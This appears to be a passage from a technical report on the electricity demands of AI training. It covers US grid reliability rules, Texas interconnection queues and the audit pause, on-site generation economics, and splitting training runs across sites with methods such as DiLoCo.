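The alert requires grid companies only to acknowledge it by 11 May and to report on their progress by 3 August. NERC's July update says that they "must implement" the seven actions, but the alert itself says that it creates no such obligation and that nobody will be penalised for failing to act. The alert does not bind data centres, because they are not registered with NERC.

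The fifth action comes closest to addressing the problem in Virginia, but its main requirement does not cover load that customers disconnect themselves. For that load, grid companies need only work with customers "where possible" to improve ride-through. The sixth action should at least make it easier to find out why sites disconnect.

The alert addresses the power swings of training less directly. It calls for ramp rates in megawatts per minute, but a site whose load drops by 320 MW and recovers two seconds later may show no change from one minute to the next. Planners can ask for more detail, including how a site behaves during power oscillations. They are also supposed to ask whether a site will do AI training, although this might be clear from its power draw.

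### Binding standards

On 16 July 2026, six days before the loss in Virginia, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write mandatory rules. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) gave NERC until 31 December to file the first standards and criteria for registering the companies they would cover. A plan for further standards is due by 1 March 2027.

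Registration would be a significant change because NERC's standards have traditionally applied to companies that plan or run the grid, and have left those companies to manage demand. National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026) points out that the Federal Power Act already gives FERC authority over "all users, owners and operators" of the main grid. The order may be FERC's first attempt to use that authority on a class of electricity consumers.

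NERC's April draft would have covered sites of 20 MW or more connected at 60,000 volts or above. By August, NERC had raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100,000 volts. At about 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling, 50 MW can power about 20,000 Blackwell GPUs, so the rules would still cover every site large enough for a frontier training run. Both the owner and the operator of such a site would have to register.

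In August, NERC (2026) put three new standards and two revised ones out for comment. The new ones cover connection studies and modelling data, communication with grid operators, and the coordination and monitoring of protective equipment. They would make much of the May alert binding. The drafts passed their final ballot in October but still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

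This first set of standards does not specify which disturbances a data centre must ride through. NERC expects to add minimum requirements in 2027. A draft paper it released in July proposes basing them on ERCOT's recently adopted rules, which cover voltage and frequency and control how fast a site returns to normal power after a disturbance. Individual regions could set stricter limits if their grids needed them.

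Rather than wait, PJM (2026) proposed its own requirement in September that large computational loads stay connected during ordinary faults, and it too submitted a proposal to FERC in November. The requirement would apply to new and existing sites. PJM plans to work with existing data centres on a transition, since many would have to change the settings that made them disconnect in July.

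## Securing a gigawatt: grid connections and on-site generation

Builders can finish a data centre years before the grid can supply it. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 gained roughly 700 MW of IT power between January and November 2026, and it normally assumes that computing starts 150 days after a building's roof is finished. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) puts the wait for a grid connection at 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the region. Companies that don't want to wait can build their own power plants or agree to cut their demand when the grid is short of power.

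### Why power runs short at one site

Data centres use 4 to 5% of US electricity and will use 9 to 17% by 2030, according to EPRI's scenarios in *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues). A country that can generate this much electricity over a year may still be unable to deliver a gigawatt to one site on a hot afternoon.

Suppose two power lines feed a substation and each can carry 600 MW. Planners have to assume that one may fail, so the substation can safely supply only 600 MW. If existing customers use up to 400 MW, a new customer can have only 200 MW, even when power plants elsewhere stand idle. A 1,000 MW data centre would need two more lines of the same size.

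Weak lines can also limit a power plant's output. If a fault cuts a line that carries power away from a generator, it can speed up and fall out of step with the grid. In a simple model in *Flexible Training Workloads in Large-Scale AI Data Centers for Transient-Stability Support* (Kim, 2026), a generator rated at 1,241 megavolt-amperes could safely produce only 665 MW. At 670 MW, a fault on one of its two lines made it lose step.

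Analysts disagree about whether the US is short of power plants as well as power lines. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, sees no energy shortage and blames the backlog of power plants and data centres waiting to connect to the grid. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, think generation is a bottleneck too. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells the models behind its forecasts. They estimate that US grids gain barely 15 GW a year of firm capacity, the part operators can count on when demand peaks. After subtracting the reserves that operators must hold, they expect spare capacity to fall below zero by 2027. The two accounts overlap, since new power plants cannot add firm capacity until they are connected.

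### From application to energisation

A developer applies to the local utility with a site, a maximum load and a connection date. Engineers check whether the new load would overload any line or transformer, including when another one has failed. They also simulate faults to see whether voltages and generators would recover. If the network is too weak, the utility plans upgrades, such as a larger substation or a new line. It orders transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers, installs and tests them, and then switches on the site's supply.

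Equipment shortages cause much of the delay after the studies. Newkirk and colleagues report backlogs of several years for transformers, high-voltage breakers and the special steel in transformer cores. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a typical case in which a utility agrees to supply 500 MW in 2027, then delays it to 2029 because it cannot get the equipment. The developer may already have posted a large deposit or promised to pay for the power whether or not it uses it, while the utility often pays no penalty for the delay.

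Newkirk and colleagues took the range of 2.5 to 5 years from records of power plants that connected between 2018 and 2023. They consider these records the best available guide to waits for large loads, but the range is uncertain because a data centre needs a different study from a power plant and the number of applications has risen sharply since then.

Texas has published the most detailed timetable for large loads. Its grid operator, ERCOT, used to study projects one at a time, but each new project could change the power flows that earlier studies had assumed. ERCOT (2026) says this forced costly repeat studies and delayed projects that were further along. It therefore decided to study all eligible projects of 75 MW or more together, starting with a group called Batch Zero. The state's Public Utility Commission approved the rules and the following schedule on 18 June 2026.

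| Step | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Developers submit earlier studies and a computer model of the site | 10 July 2026 |
| Developers show control of the land and post financial security | 24 July 2026 |
| ERCOT sorts projects by how far earlier studies have progressed | 7 August 2026 |
| ERCOT begins the joint study | 2 September 2026 |
| Each project learns how much power it can have in each year from 2028 to 2032 | April 2027 |
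| Developers make a binding commitment | June 2027 |
| ERCOT publishes the final plan for new lines and substations | Autumn 2027 |

A project whose share of the power depended on the study would have waited about 18 months after the first deadline to receive any of that share, and possibly more than five years to receive all of it.

### The Texas queue and the pause

ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, told state senators in July that large loads totalling about 474 GW were seeking connections as of June (*ERCOT Update*, 2026). Data centres made up around 90% of this. The Texas grid's record demand, set on 22 July, is 91 GW (Casper, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, 2026).

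Most of the queue will probably never be built, or at least not this decade. Its data centres total about 427 GW, more than three times the 132 GW of IT capacity that EPRI's highest scenario projects for the whole country in 2030. In March, only 3.9 GW of large loads were running in Texas and another 5.2 GW had permission to start, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, which compiled the figures from ERCOT's slides. Entering Batch Zero required security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a gigawatt. That is less than 0.2% of the price of a gigawatt of Nvidia racks, so it does little to deter a well-funded company from holding places at several sites.

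On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres seeking grid connections. ERCOT (2026) confirms that it paused the Batch Zero study the same day. It also stopped approving the energisation of data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more, so the order could delay finished buildings as well as planned ones. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) lists the information the state wanted, including each project's owners, tax incentives, water use and on-site power plants.

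ERCOT kept sorting projects during the pause and told utilities the provisional results on 3 September. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the totals:

| Category | Projects | Load | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load | 204 | 66.4 GW | Keeps the capacity that earlier studies supported |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 GW | May receive all, part or none of its request |
| Excluded | 373 | 302.2 GW | Waits for a later batch |

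These add up to 735 projects, while news reports put the queue at more than 1,800. ERCOT's breakdown in late July had only 688, so the 1,800 figure must count something other than the projects ERCOT sorted. The base load alone would raise the state's peak demand by up to 73%.

According to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, the pause did not apply to sites outside ERCOT's territory or to those that bring their own power. But seven weeks later, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres. This affected on-site gas plants, which need air permits. The regulator resumed issuing permits on 16 November.

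No public notice had lifted the grid pause by 28 November. On 3 December, KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that 95% of projects had answered the audit. ERCOT plans to finish the audit by 10 December and present the findings to the commission on 17 December. The next step may depend more on politics than on the findings, because Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has pledged a moratorium on data centres when she takes office.

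Texas is also changing what developers pay. In November, commission staff proposed a standard contract that would require large customers to pay the full cost of their connection equipment. Each customer's minimum bill would depend on its contracted peak demand, and ERCOT could reassign the customer's capacity in some circumstances. These terms would make it more expensive to hold a place without building.

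### A 760 MW campus with a 30-minute limit

In May, before the pause, the commission approved a 760 MW data centre beside a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County. The main condition, set out in ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026), is that within 30 minutes of an instruction from ERCOT, the data centre must cut its demand or switch to backup generators, and the plant must send its full output to the grid.

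The condition exists because the gas plant already served other customers. A data centre that takes power directly from an existing plant avoids some of the network's limits but leaves less generation for everyone else. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, therefore requires a review of any plan to put a load of 75 MW or more on the same site as a generator connected before September 2025. Newer generators do not need this review.

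ERCOT first warns the site that a cut may be necessary, then orders the cut, and later tells the site when it can resume. According to White & Case, the site receives no payment for emergency cuts and cannot join ERCOT's paid programmes for reducing demand. Utility Dive reports that in July the commission refused to exempt a second data centre at a wind farm from the rule. The developer had requested the exemption because the two data centres together would use about 525 MW and the wind farm could produce only 265.5 MW. The commission also required the second data centre to disconnect itself physically if necessary.

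### Federal rules

Most of these decisions rest with Texas because ERCOT's grid is largely separate from those of other states. Davis Graham's *Texas And ERCOT* (2026) explains that FERC, the federal energy regulator, has no authority over wholesale sales, transmission service or connections that stay within ERCOT's grid. The federal government can still intervene in an emergency. During a cold spell in January 2026, the Department of Energy issued instructions to ERCOT and to owners of backup generators in *Order No. 202-26-01*.

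In the rest of the country, federal rules are expanding. The Department of Energy proposed that FERC take charge of connecting large loads, and FERC has since issued an order. Interconnection.fyi's *Amazon Goes Nuclear in ERCOT, Virginia Weighs Overhaul to Transmission Funding* points to commentary on that order. FERC had already ruled on how data centres in PJM's territory can share a site with a power plant. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central US, has its own framework for very large loads. Developers therefore face different terms in each region, in addition to the reliability standards that NERC is writing.

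### Generating power on site

A gas turbine burns gas to spin a generator. Small turbines derived from aircraft engines start quickly and come in units of tens of megawatts. Large plants can use the exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine. This arrangement, called a combined cycle, produces more electricity from the same fuel. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that power from plants of 10 to 20 MW costs 25 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The cost is about 15 cents lower for systems of around 300 MW than for the smallest systems they modelled.

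The main problem is getting the turbines. Newkirk and colleagues cite waiting lists of four to seven years, though one manufacturer offers delivery in three. They assume that 30% of construction cannot begin until the turbine arrives, so a plant that takes 40 months to build needs

36 + 0.3 × 40 = 48 months.

Piston engines and fuel cells can let sites avoid this queue. A piston engine burns gas to drive a generator, while a fuel cell turns gas into electricity chemically, without burning it. Both come in small units that a site can add as it grows. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that makers such as Bergen Engines, Wärtsilä and the fuel-cell company Bloom Energy have done remarkably well, and that getting around the turbine shortage proved far easier than many had feared.

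A site without a grid connection needs spare generators to cover breakdowns. It also has to absorb the swings in power demand from training. A 320 MW drop in demand, which a large grid can share among many generators, is nearly a third of the output of a one-gigawatt plant. Batteries are therefore useful even where gas supplies all the energy.

Some planned on-site gas projects are as large as the largest power stations. In February, Texas approved 93 turbines for Fermi America's campus, which would be larger than any fossil-fuel plant in the US (Plautz, 2026, *Texas approves data center behemoth's massive gas power play*). Pacifico Energy has air permits for a site with 7.65 GW of gas, solar and storage and plans to deliver its first power in early 2027 (Energy Central, *Texas approves 'largest permitted data center campus' in the U.S*). These permits and plans do not yet show how fast such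 plants can be built.

Air pollution is a common reason for local opposition. Burning gas also releases about 0.35 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in an efficient combined-cycle plant and 0.5 to 0.6 tonnes in a simple-cycle turbine. A site drawing a steady gigawatt would emit about 3 million tonnes a year with combined-cycle plants and 4 to 5 million with simple-cycle turbines.

Nuclear power avoids these emissions, but for now using it mostly means buying from existing reactors. Amazon has asked to take up to 1,200 MW from the Comanche Peak plant in Texas. Energy News Beat's *Amazon Wants Half of a Texas Nuclear Plant Behind the Meter* says the commission must decide by 12 December, and that ERCOT and the commission's staff support the request if the site accepts a 30-minute cutoff. Small reactors are unlikely to be ready in time to meet near-term demand, according to earlier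 research cited by Newkirk and colleagues.

### The cost of waiting for cheaper power

In a study published in November 2026, Newkirk and colleagues compared slow, cheap power with fast, expensive power. They modelled a data centre with 100,000 H100s at 4,317 locations in the continental US. For each location, they calculated the hourly load from training and cooling, which peaked at about 131 MW. They designed the cheapest solar-and-battery system and the cheapest gas plant that could meet the full load in 99% of hours, and compared both with buying from the grid.

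To the cost of energy they added the value of the computing lost while the site waited for power:

speed-adjusted cost per kWh = (cost of power system + value of idle GPUs) / energy delivered.

They discounted all three amounts at 7% a year and valued an idle GPU at $2.40 an hour, the market price for renting an H100. At that price, 100,000 idle GPUs lose

100,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.40 ≈ $2.1 billion a year.

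Energy costs much less. The same GPUs use about 0.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, including cooling. Electricity from solar and batteries in West Texas costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 5.5 cents for grid power in Houston, so choosing solar adds about $190 million a year, or roughly $2.3 billion over 25 years discounted at 7%. The two options cost about the same if solar is ready one year before the grid, and solar is far cheaper if it is ready three years before.

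The study assumes that solar takes two years to permit and build and gas takes four. The grid is generally cheapest if the cost of idle GPUs is ignored. When the cost of GPUs sitting idle during the delay is included, solar with batteries is cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in 15%. If gas takes three years instead of four, solar with batteries is cheapest in 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%. The grid is most competitive where power is cheap and connections are quick, as in East Texas and Georgia.

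The best solar design keeps the power as direct current from the panels to the chips, which avoids inverters and saves an average of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 18%, compared with a conventional system. But some of the protective equipment is not yet on the market. Cost also depends heavily on how long cloudy spells last, because the battery has to last through the longest one. A site in western Colorado and one in foggy northern California receive nearly the same sunlight over a year, yet power costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California site.

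The value of an idle GPU is the weakest part of the calculation. A company that knows its power will be late can delay buying chips or install them elsewhere, so it loses only the profit on the computing, not the full rental price. Solar beats the grid at the median location only if a GPU-hour is worth more than $1.61. If chips and other costs took up half of the $2.40 rental price, the remaining $1.20 would favour the grid in most places. Newkirk and colleagues reply, in effect, that the rental price is a minimum, since a company racing to train a frontier model may value its chips at much more. That is plausible for a few companies but not for the whole industry.

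The result may not extend to a gigawatt either. Solar panels that average a quarter of their rated output would need at least 4 GW of capacity to supply a steady gigawatt, before accounting for battery losses and cloudy weather. At the study's figure of 4.17 acres per megawatt, they would cover about 17,000 acres, or 67 square kilometres. A gas plant needs far less land and becomes cheaper per unit as it grows. The study also leaves out engines and fuel cells, which may be quicker to obtain than turbines. It therefore provides stronger evidence that speed is worth paying for than that solar is the best way to get it.

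### Connecting sooner by accepting cuts

A grid built for its busiest hours has spare capacity in most others. In the earlier example, a substation could safely supply 600 MW and existing customers used up to 400 MW, which left 200 MW for a newcomer. Suppose those customers use more than 300 MW in only 88 hours a year, or 1% of the time. A data centre that agreed to cut back in those hours could connect 300 MW instead of 200 MW without new lines. A second flexible data centre would gain less, because the first would already be using most of the spare capacity.

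Texas offers this bargain under the Batch Zero rules. Mondaq's *PUCT Approves "Batch Zero" Framework* explains that each studied project receives a firm limit, which is the amount of power it can draw without being told to cut back. A project that wants more can let ERCOT control its use above that limit. For example, a 1,000 MW site with a firm limit of 300 MW could use up to 1,000 MW when the local lines had spare capacity, but ERCOT could reduce it to 300 MW at any time. Alternatively, the site could build its own generators for the other 700 MW.

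Training suits this arrangement better than most large loads. A run can save a checkpoint in seconds or minutes, so 30 minutes is enough to save, ramp down gradually and stop. Unlike stopping a factory, stopping a run wastes no materials, and no user is waiting for an answer. The operator can also slow the run instead of stopping it, by lowering each GPU's power limit or dropping some replicas. But a site like Meta's, which already runs its GPUs below their maximum power, has already made the power cuts that slow training least.

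Idle chips are still expensive. On Newkirk and colleagues' figures, an H100 draws about one kilowatt with cooling, so each kilowatt-hour a site gives up costs around $2.30 in lost computing, about 40 times the price of grid power in Houston. No ordinary discount on electricity would persuade an operator to stop, but an earlier grid connection might. In the substation example, cutting 100 MW for 88 hours a year costs at most $20 million, while waiting a year for the extra 100 MW would cost $2 billion. Frequent cuts make the arrangement less attractive because each stop adds a slow restart.

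Kim proposes that data centres help stabilise the grid by increasing their load after a fault. A data centre near the affected generators would start paused training jobs almost at once, and the extra load would keep the generators from speeding up. In simulations of the Korean grid, sudden increases of 65 to 522 MW allowed plants to run at higher output without losing stability. The simulations assume that the load rises in a single step within about 0.07 seconds, which no data centre has been shown to do. The chips would also have to sit idle until a fault occurred, so the service would probably cost more than it is worth.

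### The dispute over whether power is the limit

Leaders of AI companies usually describe power as the main constraint. Gillett quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy. Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects power to limit every future data centre. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that on-site generation will supply well over half of new US data centres from 2028.

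Their forecast depends on annual additions of US data centre capacity rising from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030, far more than the 15 to 20 GW of firm capacity they expect the grid to gain each year. Even in EPRI's highest scenario, data centres add only about 15 GW a year on average between 2024 and 2030. At that rate, the grid could supply a much larger share of new data centres, although other new customers would compete for the same power. EPRI also warns against treating announced capacity as a forecast of peak demand.

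*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, a December 2025 Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and colleagues, argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The price of computing hardware supports this view, because a company that can afford the chips can usually afford expensive power as well. A gigawatt of Nvidia racks costs more than $28 billion, or about $5.6 billion a year if they last five years. Paying an extra 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for on-site power adds about $440 million a year, or 8% of the annual hardware cost. An extra 20 cents adds $1.75 billion, or 31%.

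The two sides disagree less than they appear to. SemiAnalysis thinks the grid cannot keep up but on-site generation can fill the gap, which is compatible with Epoch's conclusion. Zuckerberg could also make the same complaint even if Meta could get more power by paying more or building elsewhere. The rapid growth of the largest sites suggests that power has so far had more effect on where and when companies build than on how much they build.

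A rich developer can outbid others for a turbine or a transformer, but developers as a group cannot install more than the factories produce. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the US market for on-site data centre power to pass 50 GW a year by 2029. Reaching that level would take several projects the size of Pacifico's every year, and Pacifico has not yet delivered any power.

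## Splitting one training run across several sites

A developer that cannot get a gigawatt at one site may be able to get 300 MW at each of four. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from October 2025, gives reasons why utilities might prefer this. If an AI company goes bankrupt, a utility can replace a 300 MW customer more easily than a 5 GW one. A very large site may also need new transmission lines, since even the highest-capacity US corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Epoch also cites an estimate that the US grid could supply another 76 GW of data centres if they reduced their power use for 22 hours a year.

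Splitting a site into smaller ones does not remove the years-long wait for a grid connection, since Epoch notes that requests as small as 200 MW face it too. In synchronous training, the sites must also exchange gradients over long links at every step.

### Gradients over long links

Each site first adds up the gradients of its own chips, so only one combined gradient has to leave the site. Nvidia's communication software can do this in three stages. It combines the gradients within each site and divides the result among the chips, exchanges matching pieces between sites, and then shares the totals within each site. With two sites, the exchange takes

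(parameters × bits per value) / bandwidth + distance × 5 microseconds per km.

The last term is the time a signal takes to travel through the fibre. Microsoft's linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles (about 1,130 km) apart, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Launches 'World's First AI Superfactory'*, so the delay is around 6 milliseconds if the fibre runs straight.

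Exchanging 16-bit gradients for a model with two trillion parameters means sending 32 terabits in each direction. The table assumes that each step takes 20 seconds of computing, about the length of a step in Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs, and that the chips wait during the exchange.

| Bandwidth in each direction | Time for the exchange | Share of total time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Gbps | 1.8 hours | over 99% |
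| 400 Gbps | 80 seconds | 80% |
| 51.2 Tbps (one pair of fibres with 64 channels) | 0.63 seconds | 3% |
| 6,000 Tbps (about 120 pairs) | 0.01 seconds | 0.05% |

Distance adds little to the exchange time except on the fastest link, where the delay accounts for half of it. The chips can also overlap some of the exchange with computing by sending the gradients of the model's last layers while they compute those of earlier ones. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 GPUs split between two data centres some 1,000 km apart, and kept over 96% of the throughput of a single site. Keeping throughput this high is harder with more GPUs, because each step then has less computing time to overlap with the exchange.

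### Full synchronisation at 10 gigawatts

Epoch's design applies this approach at a much larger scale. It places data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern US, each with 300 to 800 MW of unused capacity, and connects them with a 4,800 km ring of fibre. Together the data centres would draw 10 GW and hold about 3.7 million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch chose a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and 2,000 trillion tokens of training data. The run would need about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

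The step time depends on how large a batch can usefully be. Extrapolating from published experiments, Epoch puts the critical batch size at 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, each step can take 4.8 seconds. Exchanging 16-bit gradients around the ring at 6,000 Tbps takes

(72 × 10^12 × 16) / (6 × 10^15) + 4,800 × 0.000005 ≈ 0.19 + 0.02 ≈ 0.22 seconds.

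That is just under 5% of the step, so the network would add at most five days to the run.

Epoch estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with about $290 million for the fibre and $120 million for switches. The data centre buildings would cost $90 billion and the GPU racks another $150 billion, so the network adds less than 0.2% to the total. Epoch does not estimate how long the network would take to build, but warns that permits for fibre across several states would be complicated. A company can save time by using fibre it already owns. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* reports that the company joined its AI sites with some new fibre and some it had bought years earlier.

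The design is convincing on bandwidth, but Epoch's assumptions about utilisation and power supply are optimistic. Epoch assumes an MFU of 30% against the 8-bit peak, while many published 8-bit results are nearer 20%. At 20%, the run would take 150 days, although longer steps would reduce the network's share of the time to 3%. Epoch also concedes that these particular power plants are unlikely to offer so much capacity.

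The calculation leaves out hardware failures, which are a more serious problem. At the per-GPU failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a run on 3.7 million GPUs would fail about every 80 seconds. If each restart took ten minutes, the run would make practically no progress.

Spreading the load also has limited benefits for the grid. It relieves local lines, but all 23 sites are on the same interconnected grid and would pause to exchange gradients at the same moment. If GPUs take 40% of the 10 GW and their power drops by 80%, the combined swing is 3.2 GW, not much less than the load that PJM lost in July 2026. Batteries or filler work would have to smooth out this swing in every training step.

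Epoch expects developers to enlarge single sites first and connect several only when they have no other option, probably for runs above 10 GW. A single site has fewer links that can fail, simpler software and fewer permits. It can also run any future training method, including one that needs more communication than today's.

### Synchronising rarely with DiLoCo

Google researchers introduced a different approach in 2023. DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, lets each site train alone for many steps before the sites compare results. One round works as follows:

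1. All sites start with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains on its own data for H steps, using an ordinary update rule such as Adam.
3. Each site calculates how far every parameter has moved, and the sites average these changes.
4. A second update rule, the outer optimiser, treats the average change as a gradient and updates the shared parameters. Every site copies the result and starts the next round.

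With M sites, the average change in a parameter is

Δ = [(old − new₁) + (old − new₂) + … + (old − new_M)] / M.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and four sites move it to 0.90, 0.94, 0.98 and 0.86. Simply averaging the four copies would give 0.92, a drop of 0.08. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also has momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If the parameter has been falling for several rounds, it may go below 0.92. Google found that this method produces much better models than simple averaging.

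Synchronising every H steps divides the total traffic by H, but the whole model still has to cross the link at the end of each round. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. With 24 fragments, each sent once every 24 steps, the two-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would send 1.3 terabits per step. Sending that in 20 seconds requires a 67 Gbps link, or 17 Gbps if the sites round the changes to 4 bits.

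Saving bandwidth this way makes training less efficient, because the sites' copies of the model drift apart between updates and their average may be worse than any one of them. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments in which going from one group of chips to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. On the same trend, 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much computation for the same result. The penalty shrinks as models grow, so 1.8 is probably too high for a frontier model. Even so, full synchronisation adds at most 5% to the training time in Epoch's design, and the network it needs costs a tiny fraction of what the chips cost. A company that can lay fibre therefore has little reason to use DiLoCo just to save bandwidth.

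### Decoupled DiLoCo

A stronger reason to loosen synchronisation is to stop one site's problems from holding up the others. In the original DiLoCo, every site still waits for the slowest at the end of each round. Google's 2026 version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removes this wait.

The chips form groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model. A separate program, the syncer, runs on ordinary processors and keeps the shared version. In Google's tests, the syncer updates one of the model's 24 fragments at every step. It collects that fragment from the learners that are ready, combines their changes and sends back the result. Meanwhile, the learners keep training, and they replace their version of the fragment when the new one arrives about two steps later.

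The syncer can proceed with a single learner, but it waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. It gives each learner a weight of

tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken).

Suppose one learner processes 24 units of data in 24 steps, so its weight is 24. A slow learner that processes only 12 units in 12 steps gets a weight of 12. A learner that has lost half its chips might take all 24 steps but process only 12 units, so its weight is 6. A learner that has failed completely has a weight of zero until it returns and copies the current state from a healthy one, and the others keep training in the meantime.

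The table compares this method, using eight learners, with ordinary synchronous training. The bandwidth figures are for a 5-billion-parameter model trained with one-second steps on chips that spend 95% of their time computing.

| Measure | Synchronous | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth between eight sites (simulated) | 198 Gbps | 3.3 Gbps, or 0.84 with 4-bit values |
| Effective training time, 1.2 million chips (simulated) | 27%, or 58% if the run continues on healthy chips | 88% |
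| Text benchmarks, 9-billion-parameter model | 67.8 | 68.0 |
| Image benchmarks, 9-billion-parameter model | 56.2 | 55.3 |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's summary of the work, highlights two comparisons: the new method uses 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth against 198 Gbps, and achieves 88% against 27% when chips fail. Both overstate the new method's advantage. About a factor of four in the bandwidth reduction comes from rounding to 4 bits, and the fairer baseline for failures is the 58% achieved by a synchronous run that continues on healthy chips, as Google's own runs do.

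The simulated chips also fail about 9.5 times as often as Meta's GPUs. At Meta's rate, Epoch's 3.7 million GPUs would therefore have about as many failures as 390,000 of Google's simulated chips. For clusters of 300,000 to 600,000 chips, Google's model gives an effective training time of 69 to 80% for the synchronous method and 94 to 96% for eight learners. The gain from using eight learners is still much larger than the 5% that Epoch's run would lose to its network.

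Any loss of quality looks small, but the tests could easily fail to detect one. In Google's experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, ten times as much training data raised the average text score by 6.7 points. At that rate, losing a third of the compute would lower the score by only about 1.2 points, and scores vary by more than that for other reasons. After further training, the 5-billion-parameter model from Decoupled DiLoCo scored 2.8 points lower than the synchronous one on a knowledge test and 11.6 points higher on a mathematics test. Adding learners may reduce quality more. When Google used 16 learners instead of eight for the 2-billion-parameter model, its image score fell from 37.6 to 33.6, though its text score did not change.

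Google also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. Training ran at about the same speed as with all the chips in one data centre, while synchronous training over those links was more than ten times slower. Google calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large synchronous run would arrange more bandwidth. The test measured speed, and the published comparisons of model quality only go up to 9 billion parameters.

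The method also helps with mismatched hardware, which hampered SpaceX's attempt to join Colossus 1 with other sites. Google tested eight learners on two generations of its TPUs, with the slowest at least 18% behind the fastest. Updating only when all eight were ready kept the chips busy 84% of the time. Updating as soon as any one learner was ready raised this to 100%, but the average image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the brief wait for other learners, the chips stayed fully busy and the score recovered to 37.0.

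Learners that do not train in step should also cause smaller swings in grid demand. If the 23 sites in Epoch's design dipped independently, their combined swing would typically be 3.2/√23, or about 0.7 GW. The main drawback is that the result depends on which learners are ready at each update, so Google records every exchange and failure to let engineers repeat a run exactly.

### Training over the ordinary internet

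If 2 Gbps is enough to join data centres, volunteers or small companies might try to pool their computers over ordinary internet connections. A typical home connection uploads at about 60 Mbps. At that speed, one synchronous update of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take eight days, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years. Developers therefore combine DiLoCo with heavy compression, or place different layers of the model on different computers.

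In December 2025, Epoch estimated that the largest models trained this way had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. Compute for the largest such models had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close in about five years.

The largest such run since then trained Covenant-72B, a model with 73 billion parameters, using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Its developers compressed the data exchanged between computers 146-fold with hardly any loss of quality, and the computers spent 94.5% of their time computing. But the run used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4 (2025), and the model was about as good as Meta's Llama 2 70B (2023).

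Slow links also make training more expensive. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates from a simulation that splitting a large run among many small sites with 100 Mbps connections would cost about three times as much as training in one place. The estimate is rough because the simulation extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model.

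Epoch AI thinks the harder problem is finding enough chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. In 100 days, that would provide 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as was used to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network has equipment worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI computing. Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet could grow by another factor of 30 to 3,000, but is unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

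Reinforcement learning is easier to split across sites than pretraining, because the chips that generate responses need only an occasional new copy of the model. Prime Intellect, a company that develops methods for training models over the internet, used more than 800 machines to generate responses for a 32-billion-parameter model. About four fifths of the chips in Beam's reinforcement learning only generated responses, and sending a model of Beam's size over a 400 Gbps link takes about 20 seconds. A large company could therefore spread most of its reinforcement learning chips across its other sites without the huge bandwidth that synchronous pretraining needs.

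### What companies have done so far

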